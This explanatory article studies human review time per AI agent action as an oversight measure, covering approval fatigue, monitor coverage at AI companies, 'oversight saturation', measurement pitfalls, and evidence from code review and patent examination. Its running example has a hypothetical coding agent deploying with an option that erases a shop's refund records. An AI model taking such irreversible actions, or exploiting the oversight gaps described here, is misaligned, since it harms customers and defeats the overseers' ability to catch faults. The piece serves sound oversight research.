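# Human review time per AI action as a measure of oversight

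## How people review the actions of AI agents

Human review time per AI action measures how much attention people give to the work of AI agents, which are computer programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. It is the time an organisation's staff spend examining what the agents do, divided by the number of actions the agents take. Two related measures are the share of actions that a person looks at and the time between retrospective checks. An organisation can calculate all three from its records, but it is harder to tell from them whether anyone is catching mistakes.

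### Agents and their actions

An AI agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with software called a harness, which turns some of that text into operations on a computer and returns the results to the model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts using its tools and observes the result. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such loop and is not an agent in this sense.

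An action is one logged step in which an agent reads or changes something outside itself, such as running a command or sending an email. The reasoning the model writes between steps is not an action, though a reviewer may read it for clues. An action is faulty if a careful, fully informed reviewer would have stopped or reversed it.

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent to repair the discount codes. The agent opens eleven files, edits three, runs the shop's automated tests, corrects one edit after a test fails, runs the tests again and then deploys the new version to the live site. It takes these eighteen actions in a few minutes. The deployment command includes an option that rebuilds the database from scratch, which is harmless on a test machine but erases the refund records on the live site.

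### Before, during and after

A person can review that deployment before it happens, while it happens or afterwards.

Review before an action takes the form of approval. The harness displays the command and waits for the developer to accept or refuse it. This is the only stage at which a reviewer can prevent the damage entirely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states that if an agent has already done something irreversible by the time the request appears, "the interaction is notification rather than control". The developer can catch only what the screen shows. If she approved only a plan (repair the codes, test, deploy), she never saw the option that erases the records. If the harness asks about every action, the option appears at the end of the eighteenth request, after seventeen harmless ones. A long run of harmless requests makes reviewers less careful, an effect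 known as approval fatigue.

Approval also makes the agent wait. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes the AI company Anthropic as reporting that sessions with its model Claude are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input of some kind. So much waiting tempts organisations to ask for fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the system hold back only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and let the others continue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers choose according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

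The developer can watch the log during the action and interrupt it. If the deployment takes forty seconds and the log mentions the database after ten, she has thirty seconds to notice the line, understand it and stop the process. The refund records may be gone by then, but she can still keep the shop from taking orders on a broken system. Not every product allows this. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), five offer a "watch mode" for critical actions, ten provide detailed traces of actions together with the model's reasoning, and five do not let the user easily step in until the agent has finished.

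Many people do not watch agents work even when they can. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely followed an agent in real time. Instead, they glanced at the log or treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and this explanation applies less as people give agents longer tasks. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring.

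The large AI companies leave most of the monitoring to automated systems, which alert a person. Pistillo and colleagues describe one incident from OpenAI's account. The monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

On Friday, a colleague audits a random sample of 20 of the 900 actions that the shop's agents took that week, spending ten minutes on each. The chance that the sample includes the deployment is about one in 45. If it does, she, unlike the developer, has the whole log, the known outcome and the complaints from customers, and no agent is waiting for her answer. She can have the records restored from a backup and forbid the dangerous option in future, but she cannot undo what happened between the deployment and the audit.

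In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers discussed review after the fact more than any other form, and its thoroughness varied widely. One developer read and approved every line of code, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several took shortcuts, assuming that the agent had done what its plan described or that code was correct if it passed the tests. Either shortcut would have let the shop's deployment through, since the plan included "deploy" and the tests passed. Corrections also add work. When a developer sends code back to the agent, she has to reread all of it because the agent may have changed other parts too.

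People at AI companies review a tiny share of agents' work. According to figures from Anthropic compiled by Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, each the record of a whole session, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million, and people read at most one in a million. This counts only dedicated safety review, not what engineers see of their own agents' work. The 50 transcripts are also not a random sample, because automated filtering selects them from the flagged ones.

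### The capacity constraint

Approval, watching and audit all draw on the same supply of reviewers' time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-assisted submissions than they can examine, states the limit as an inequality. The number of outputs that need review, multiplied by the time each needs, must not exceed the reviewer time available. For agents it reads:

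N × t ≤ review capacity

Here N is the number of actions in a period, t is the time each action needs for review at the depth the organisation requires, and review capacity is the total time the available reviewers can spend reviewing at that depth. If the organisation requires review of only a share c of the actions, the left side becomes c × N × t.

If a shop has two reviewers who can each give three hours a day, they have 360 minutes in total. If an adequate review takes two minutes, 120 actions a day require 240 minutes, so the reviewers have enough time. With 600 actions a day, they would need 1,200 minutes. They can then review 180 actions properly and ignore the other 420, or give each of the 600 actions 36 seconds. Attention per action, the total review time divided by the total number of actions, is 36 seconds in both cases.

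As volume grows, missed errors can rise much faster than caught ones. If 5% of actions are faulty and a reviewer who takes two minutes flags 80% of the faulty ones, then at 120 actions a day reviewers catch an average of 4.8 faulty actions and miss 1.2. At 600 actions a day, 30 are faulty. If the reviewers pick 180 actions at random, they catch an average of 7.2 faulty ones and miss 22.8. They miss 19 times as many as before, but in the shop's records they catch 50% more. Naito describes the same problem, that undetected errors grow with volume while institutions see and respond to only the errors they detect. Spending 36 seconds on each of the 600 actions would catch more than spending two minutes on each of 180 only if reviewers still flagged more than 24% of the faulty ones. Whether they would depends on how detection falls as review time shrinks.

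Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The multiplication is reasonable, but in most settings nobody has measured the right value of t or the load at which reviewers' work begins to deteriorate. Naito's argument that overload will persist also depends on conditions that do not all hold for agents. It concerns patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit and the institution does not control how many submissions arrive. A company that runs its own agents can slow them down. It can also let automated tests settle some questions, and Naito excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish correctness. An overloaded review queue inside a company is therefore partly due to the company's own decisions.

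Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for a failure in which agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow, and the review process formally continues without real scrutiny. In their account, reviewers come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated decisions also tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills that the work requires. Saturation can begin long before any visible failure, so it is hard to detect from incident reports alone. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

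Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended work with automated systems erodes the critical skills that oversight needs. If so, the same two people at the shop might provide fewer minutes of good review next year. Their position paper draws largely on research into earlier kinds of automation and gives no rate for the decline. The effect of a sudden surge in flags is easier to quantify. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reads 50 transcripts a week. At that pace the backlog would last 100 weeks, though they concede that staff could work faster in an emergency.

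### Inputs and outcomes

Policies on AI often require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the system's operation. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and to machine learning, where the person's responses are used as training data. None of these meanings specifies how much the person looks at. The phrase covers both a developer who reads every line and an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* who often approves requests without much thought because of being "in a rush to deliver something".

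*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals at banks and similar firms are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the configuration or policy states. Review times can reveal this gap. If a company reports that a person approves every deployment, but its log shows a median of two seconds per approval, the approvals may be a formality.

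Review time, coverage and audit interval are input measures, which record what reviewers put into oversight. Outcome measures record the result, such as faulty actions caught or harm avoided. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose one of each for companies that use AI in their own research. The input measure is the time researchers spend on oversight, recorded with time-tracking software. The outcome measure is the proportion of AI-produced work that proved defective, computed separately for each level of oversight. Chan and colleagues expect the outcome measure to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend, because someone has to find the defects and tag each output with the review it received.

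That effort is partly why outcome figures are scarce. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how reliably human reviewers at AI companies detect problems. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Outcome measures are also hard to interpret. A reviewer who flags five of 500 actions may have caught every faulty action or only five of fifty, so a low count on its own could mean that the agent is reliable or that the reviewer is inattentive. Harm avoided is even harder to measure, because that requires estimating what would have happened without the review.

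For actions that reviewers choose at random, the expected number of catches is N × p × c × d, where N is the number of actions, p is the share that are faulty, c is coverage (the share reviewed), and d is the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer who looks at a faulty action flags it. Review time affects this number only through d. The audit interval does not affect it, but determines how long damage lasts before anyone finds it. On average, random review cannot catch a larger share of faulty actions than the share of all actions it covers, so it is weak when coverage is very low. Even with high coverage, it may catch little because d may be close to zero. The coverage limit does not apply when reviewers select actions that are more likely to be faulty. Anthropic's 50 transcripts, which its monitors had first flagged, may contain far more than a millionth of the serious cases, but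 the coverage figure cannot show whether they do. Anyone who sets or receives such figures needs to know when review time, coverage and audit interval indicate how many faulty actions people catch and how much harm they prevent.

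## Computing review time per action

To compute review time per action, an organisation has to define both "review time" and "action". Changing either definition can affect the result more than any change in how carefully people review the actions.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose the developer at the online shop spends three minutes reviewing what her agent did to the discount codes, a single task of eighteen actions. Only one action, the deployment, was hard to undo, and she spent five seconds of the three minutes on that command. Her review time can be correctly reported as three minutes per task, an average of ten seconds per action, or five seconds per hard-to-undo action.

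Large collections of logs show how wide the spread can be. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their coding agents' logs. The sessions contain about 54,000 checkpoints (saved points, each linked to a change in the code), 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. A tool call is a single request by the model to run a command, open a file or use some other tool, and most logs record an agent's actions in this form. Nobody measured how long these developers spent on review. If it had been 10,000 hours in total, the same hours would give these results:

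| Unit | Number | Review time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 18,000 | 33 minutes |
| Checkpoint | 54,000 | 11 minutes |
| Prompt | 229,000 | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Tool call | 2,000,000 | 18 seconds |

The larger units become misleading as agents do more without stopping. A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping, and it averages about nine tool calls in these logs. If a developer spends one minute reviewing each turn and the agent goes from nine calls per turn to ninety, review time per turn stays the same, but review time per call drops from about seven seconds to less than one.

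Counting merged changes, those a team accepts into its main code, leaves out everything the team threw away. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in users' commits. Counting merged changes also leaves out actions that never touch the code, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's records.

Tool calls also have a weakness as a unit, because one call can run a single command or a script containing twenty. More than 45% of the calls in the SWE-chat logs were shell commands, which agents can chain together in one call. If an updated agent writes one script where it used to make twenty calls, N falls and attention per action rises, even though review time hasn't changed. Leaving out the calls of subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of its task, also lowers N and inflates attention per action. Subagents appeared in 48% of the sessions with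 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool call is still the best starting point, because the log records it and nobody has to judge where a task begins and ends. An organisation that uses it should note when a new version of the agent changes how much work it does per call.

Counting approval requests instead would make the result depend on the product, although each request does mark a moment when a person had to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems and reports that most ask about each command or call. One, IsolateGPT, bundles related operations into one request. OpenAI's Codex can let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an operation would cross its boundary.

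Dividing total time by the number of requests can give a misleading measure of oversight, as an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group answered a request for every action. Another group first wrote standing rules and then received an average of 10.9 requests, but their total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably lower. If the two totals had been equal, dividing by requests would have given the rule-writers 65% more time per request. Their rate of blocking the seven unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower.

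### Measuring the time

The time a request stays open is easy to record but is a poor measure of review time. A permission request can stay open for forty minutes without any review because the developer is at lunch.

Meta (2022) measures waiting time and reviewing time separately in its code review. "Time In Review" is how long a change waits for its reviewers, and "Eyeball Time" is how long reviewers spend looking at it. The company wanted to shorten the wait but worried that people would respond by approving changes without reading them, so it tracked Eyeball Time as a safeguard, expecting it to fall if that happened. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), also about Meta, notes that most code review studies use the whole period from a change's publication until someone merges or abandons it, which is a cruder measure.

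Agent logs contain some of the data a better measure needs. Anthropic's *monitoring usage* documentation page lists what Claude Code can export to an organisation's own systems. One optional timer records how long each tool call waits for a permission decision, which is again the time a request stays open. A separate counter tracks active time, excluding idle periods, and divides it between the user and the machine. The page describes active time as including typing and reading responses, but it defines the user's part as "keyboard interactions". An organisation would need to check whether the counter includes time spent reading without typing before using it.

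The same logs record who or what made each permission decision, which matters for coverage. If a developer at the keyboard permanently allows a type of command, the log attributes that choice to her and later matching calls to the configuration. In non-interactive sessions and those run through Anthropic's software development kit, however, the later calls carry the same label as her original choice, so one click could be counted as 200 human decisions. Counting result records to get N causes a smaller error. It misses every action that a reviewer stopped, because a rejected call produces a decision record but no result record.

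When a log records only clicks, keystrokes and scrolling, the time spent reading between them has to be inferred. Hospitals have faced this problem for years when using logs to estimate how long doctors spend on electronic health records. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that used such logs. The usual method is to set a cut-off and assume that the user stopped working during any longer gap between events. The cut-offs ranged from five seconds to five minutes.

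The choice of cut-off can greatly change the computed review time. Suppose a reviewer opens an agent's request, scrolls after 3, 6, 40, 44 and 100 seconds, and clicks "approve" after 390. With a five-second cut-off, only the three gaps shorter than five seconds count, and her review time is 10 seconds. A 45-second cut-off gives 44 seconds, a 90-second cut-off gives 100, and a five-minute cut-off gives the full 390. During the last gap, which lasted almost five minutes, she may have been thinking about the request or away from her desk.

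Short cut-offs undercount the time people spend reading carefully. According to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*, the record system Epic stops its clock after five seconds without a click, keystroke or mouse movement. A doctor who reads a long note without touching the mouse or keyboard therefore gets credit for very little of that time. Of the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, seventeen warned that their measures might undercount use, and six warned of overcounting. Long cut-offs overcount use, particularly with tools that people leave open. In *Study of the Use of Property Probes in an Educational Setting* (2025), students often left a programming tool idle in the background, so the researchers could not use the time between the first and last events. Instead, they grouped events that fell close together and treated each group as a period of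 use. This removes long idle stretches, but it still requires choosing how large a gap to allow between events in a group.

Scrolling and opening files are better evidence of attention than an open window, but people can scroll without reading. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, though their screens may have displayed all of it. Time spent editing can also be miscounted as review. A developer who notices a wrong line in thirty seconds and spends ten minutes rewriting it is active in the file throughout, but most of that time goes to fixing the line.

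No cut-off is right for every reviewer. An organisation can fix one in advance, publish it, and recompute the figure with a shorter and a longer one to see how much the result changes. It can also watch a few reviewers at work, with their consent, and check what they did against the estimate from the log. Only eight of the 102 health-record studies reported any validation. Comparing organisations is harder still, because two companies that each report "twelve seconds per action" may have measured quite different things. Of the studies in which researchers built their own measures, seventeen reported time in the record system. Rule and colleagues found only three pairs among these that used the same definition of active time and the same denominator.

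### Coverage and depth

Once T and N are settled, the calculation is short. If reviewers look at n of the N actions, then

A = T / N = (n / N) × (T / n) = c × t

where A is attention per action, c is coverage and t is depth, the mean review time per reviewed action.

If two reviewers each work for six hours on a batch of 20,000 actions, they spend 43,200 seconds in total, so the review time per action, A, is 2.16 seconds. A is the same whether they looked at every action for 2.16 seconds or at 200 of them (1%) for 216 seconds each.

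In two seconds, a reviewer might notice a command that plainly deletes a folder, but she has no time to open the folder and see whether anyone needs it. In three and a half minutes she can check, but 99% of the actions run without her review. The first team will miss faults that take time to understand, wherever they occur, while the second will miss nearly all faults of every kind if it picks its 200 actions at random. An organisation that wants to improve has to report coverage and depth separately so that it knows which of these problems it has. The first team should look at fewer actions for longer, and the second needs more reviewers or a better way to choose which actions to review.

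Depth is also an average, so a few long reviews can raise it. If the second team approves 190 of its 200 actions in four seconds each and spends about 71 minutes on each of the other ten, the mean is still 216 seconds, but the median is four. Meta found a similar gap in its waiting times, where the median was only a few hours but the slowest quarter took as much as a day longer. Meta studied the slow end because its engineers disliked waiting, but the fast end matters more for oversight because rubber-stamping takes almost no time. A useful report gives the median and the 10th percentile of review times.

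The last correction is for consequence. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 160 of the 20,000 actions would be. A team that reviews 200 actions at random will see one or two of them, while a team that looks for them first can review all 160 and still have time for 40 others. Coverage is 1% for both teams. The second team's figures might look like this:

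| | Irreversible | Reversible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 160 | 19,840 | 20,000 |
| Reviewed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Coverage | 100% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Mean depth | 250 s | 80 s | 216 s |
| Median depth | 180 s | 35 s | 150 s |
| Fastest tenth of reviews | under 40 s | under 5 s | under 30 s |
| Attention per action | 250 s | 0.16 s | 2.16 s |

One could reduce the table to a single figure for weighted coverage by weighting each action by the harm it could do, then dividing the total weight of the reviewed actions by the total weight of all actions. If an irreversible action counts 100 times as much as any other, this team's weighted coverage is 45%, and if it counts 1,000 times as much, 89%. Nobody knows the right weight, and an organisation that wants a high score can choose a large one. Keeping the columns separate avoids the need to choose a weight.

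They still require someone to sort the actions, and software makes mistakes at this. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to label tools by what they can do, such as send, spend or delete. On a test set of 100 new tools, which deliberately included ambiguous ones, it agreed with human annotators on the main type of action 90% of the time and on the complete set of types 69% of the time. A more basic limitation is that the classifier uses only a tool's description and ignores the details of each call. At the online shop, it would give the deployment tool the same label whether or not the command included the option that rebuilds the database.

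Sorting actions by reversibility also accounts for only one kind of consequence. An agent that reads a customer's bank records changes nothing that could be reversed, but the customer may still object. Sorting by the sensitivity of the data as well, as Yan does, would identify such cases.

### What Anthropic could observe

Anthropic's February 2026 study is among the largest sources of data on how people supervise agents, but it contains no review times. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, it could see only individual tool calls. It sampled 998,481 of these calls, and Claude labelled each one for risk, human involvement and other features.

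The study mainly measures time by the length of a turn in Claude Code, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. These figures measure how long the agent worked, whether the user watched throughout or left the room.

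Long turns do not always contain many actions. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the analytics firm Jellyfish, reports that one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Anthropic found that more experienced users let the agent run without any manual approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong, and uses it to argue against rules that require approval of every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research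 Priorities* also interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

A measure based only on approvals can miss the time users spend watching an agent work. For example, a new user might approve 100 actions, spending three seconds on each. Her approval log shows complete coverage and 300 seconds of review. A year later, she turns on auto-approval, watches the agent for ten minutes and stops it once when it opens the wrong file. She has spent twice as long on review and caught a mistake, but the approval log shows zero coverage and zero seconds, just as it would if she had left the agent unattended. A log of interruptions would record that she stopped the agent, but not the time she spent watching it.

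The evidence for the change of strategy is suggestive at best. Anthropic plots auto-approval and interruption separately against experience, so the curves do not show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Users who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching faults. In a sample of 500,000, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users who had already received enough help. Even at the higher interruption rate, users let 91% of turns run without interruption, and how many of those they watched is unknown.

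On the public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This may be partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic's manual check of the labels found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, though it was almost always right when it reported no involvement. For example, Claude could count a user's message that the agent was only analysing. The label also doesn't show how much attention a person paid, since it could apply both to someone who wrote the original instruction and to someone who read every command.

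Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits files 500 times has 500 chances to enter the sample, while an agent that sends a single payment has one. The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of deployments that do something irreversible may be very different. Claude had to judge reversibility from the context of a single call, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones in tests.

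The study covers a single provider, and its data end in early 2026. It also misses any review that happens later, outside the API. If a bank's agent drafts a letter that two employees read before sending it, the tool call may look wholly autonomous. Missing such reviews undercounts human involvement, while Claude overcounts it, and nobody has measured how far the two errors offset each other.

Baumann and colleagues provide a partial check, with data up to September 2026. In their Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, broadly in line with Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model identified these objections, and the developers, who had chosen to publish their logs, may be more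 attentive than most.

Jellyfish Research comes closer to measuring attention by estimating the share of each turn during which a person was actively involved. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%), compared with 9% of the shortest nine-tenths. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because fifteen minutes of attention is half of a thirty-minute turn but a sixth of a ninety-minute one. Whether fifteen minutes was enough depends on how long a person needs to check what the agent did.

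## How long a review must take: code and patent examination

The online shop's two reviewers can either glance at every action or examine fewer of them properly. The better choice depends on how many faults people find at each speed. Software engineers have studied this since the 1970s, and two legal scholars have studied it at the US Patent Office, where examiners get fewer hours per application as they are promoted.

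### Inspecting code

In a code review, programmers read a colleague's change to a program before it goes into use. The most thorough form is the formal inspection. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described it from experience at IBM. About four people each study the code on their own, then meet. One of them explains the logic piece by piece while the others look for errors. A moderator records each error and keeps the group from discussing how to fix it. Afterwards the author makes the corrections and the moderator checks them. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

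For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan suggested that people prepare at 125 lines an hour and inspect at 150. He limited meetings to two hours, with at most two a day, because most teams found fewer errors after that. At these rates, a thousand lines take each person eight hours of preparation and nearly seven hours of meetings, or about 59 hours for a team of four. One person reading at 200 lines an hour needs only five hours, so the inspection gives each line almost twelve times as much reviewer time. Using 150 lines an hour as a standard for a single reviewer leaves out the preparation and the other three readers.

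Fagan offered these rates as a starting point for schedules, to be replaced by a project's own records. He did not compare fast inspections with slow ones. In his second example, a team at the insurer Aetna worked much faster, inspecting the code of a 4,439-statement business program at 539 statements an hour. The inspections of the program's design and code together found 82% of all the errors found by the end of its first six months in use. A safe speed for one kind of code may therefore be far too slow or too fast for another.

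### The Cisco study

Most companies now use a lighter form of review, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen and type comments beside it. The best-known advice on review speed comes from SmartBear, which sells review software. In 2006 it finished a ten-month study of 50 Cisco developers who used its product. The company reported on CMCrossroads, a website for software engineers, that the developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. SmartBear advised reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

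The evidence for these limits is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Conley goes through the full results in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The defect records in the software were unreliable, so the researchers read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted a defect whenever the review had led to a change in the code. They found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, the number per thousand lines was below average in 87% of cases. But at least 61% of all the reviews were below average, because that many found no defects.

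The threshold of 450 lines an hour is also partly a product of arithmetic. Conley reports that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, with little variation. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines. At 450 lines an hour the reviewer finds 33, almost exactly the average, and at 1,000 only 15. The figure falls steadily as speed rises, with no point where attention collapses. Speed still matters, because a faster reader misses more defects in each file. But if the hourly rate is constant, a reviewer who reads twice as much code half as carefully finds the same number of defects, and the data are no basis for preferring one speed to another.

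Slower reviews may also find more defects for reasons other than the extra time. A reviewer who finds a defect stops to describe it, so code with many defects takes longer to review. Difficult code slows people down and probably contains more errors. Careful reviewers may be both slower and better, in which case telling a careless one to slow down might achieve little. A reviewer who quickly reads a simple, correct change and finds nothing has done nothing wrong, but the review counts as poor by this measure.

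SmartBear's advice to stop reviewing after an hour does not follow from its other two limits, 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour, although the company's summary derives it from them. A person who reads 400 lines at 200 an hour stays within both limits but takes two hours. The company also cites a drop in performance after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated work, which is a better reason to take a break.

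### Allowing for differences between people

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed one of these problems by accounting for the developer's ability. Their two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record their time and defects at each step. Review speed still affected the share of defects that programmers removed. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

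This is the best support for the figure of 200 lines an hour, and it measures something close to a detection rate, whereas the Cisco study only counted what reviewers found. However, the programmers were checking their own work and knew what each line was supposed to do. Someone reviewing an agent's code has to work that out first. Also, no one assigned the speeds, so a programmer may have read faster when the program was easy.

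An exception appears in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), which analysed 162 code inspections from a project that maintained a high-reliability system. Inspections faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour removed an average of 72% of the defects, compared with 61% for slower ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that speed did harm. Paulk suggested that the project's many checks made up for a weakness in any one of them. That would explain why few defects reached users, but not why the fast inspections themselves did no worse. Perhaps experienced inspectors sped up when the code was easy to check.

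Across all his data, Paulk found that people generally removed a larger share of defects when they reviewed more slowly, but he could not identify a best speed. He recommended setting a speed for each person, or weighing the cost of review against the cost of repairing defects later.

Later research on large projects has not settled the matter. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects*, studied the software framework Qt and the browser Chrome. They counted a review as rushed if it covered more than 200 lines an hour, and tested whether parts of the program with more rushed reviews had more defects after release. Rushed reviews were a significant predictor of defects in three of six Chrome releases. An earlier team had found a strong effect in one release of Qt, but it disappeared when Krutauz and colleagues repeated the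 analysis. Their models predicted defects about as well without any information on reviews.

This does not show that rushing a review is safe. Code with a history of defects also tends to have more authors and a different pattern of review, and the effects of correlated factors are hard to separate statistically. The measure of speed is also crude. It runs until the review ends, so a change that waits overnight and then gets a ten-second glance counts as a slow, careful review.

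An experiment could avoid most of these difficulties by assigning review times at random. Researchers ran a similar experiment on 88 inspections of a compiler at Lucent in 1994 and 1995, but they varied the number of reviewers and teams rather than the speed of review (University of Maryland lecture slides, 2010).

### Patent examiners

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot set out a reason for rejecting it has to grant the patent. Reviewers of AI agents are often in the same position, because they can approve a command with one click but have to work out what is wrong with it before they can refuse it.

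Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications that the Patent Office had decided by July 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The office sets the hours by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and an examiner who rises from grade GS-7 to GS-14 gets about half as many hours per application. The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. Its grant rates cover all fields and are given in percentage points above the GS-7 rate.

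| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

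As their hours fell, examiners also seemed to search less. The share of a patent's citations to earlier work that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by four percentage points. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step, fell by a similar amount as a share of all rejections. Rejections that need no search for earlier work held up better. The equivalent for people who review agents would be missing faults that appear only when they put two facts together, such as the shop's deployment command, which is harmless on a test machine but not on the live site.

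This study is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the research on code, because examiners do not choose their hours. The office mostly assigns applications at random within a technical field, so a promotion does not usually bring easier cases. Frakes and Wasserman also compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, which removes lasting differences in skill or leniency. Promotions came after different lengths of service, so they could partly separate the effect of having fewer hours from the effect of experience. Grant rates jumped at each of the later promotions and then tended to drift down until the next. At GS-14, an examiner's rate eventually fell by about seven percentage points, which suggests that people learn to make better use of the shorter time.

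The remaining weakness is that the last two promotions also reduce supervision. Examiners gain the right to sign some decisions alone, and then all of them. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which don't change the formal rules on supervision. But once they allow for experience, more than half of the total rise comes at the last two promotions, and some of that part may be due to less supervision rather than less time.

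The evidence on validity is also indirect. Frakes and Wasserman looked at signs of a patent's value, such as whether its owner paid to keep it in force. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew after four years if the examiner had been at GS-14 instead of GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight. Frakes and Wasserman did not test whether the patents were legally valid, though Naito cites their study as showing that examiners with fewer hours grant patents "of lower average validity".

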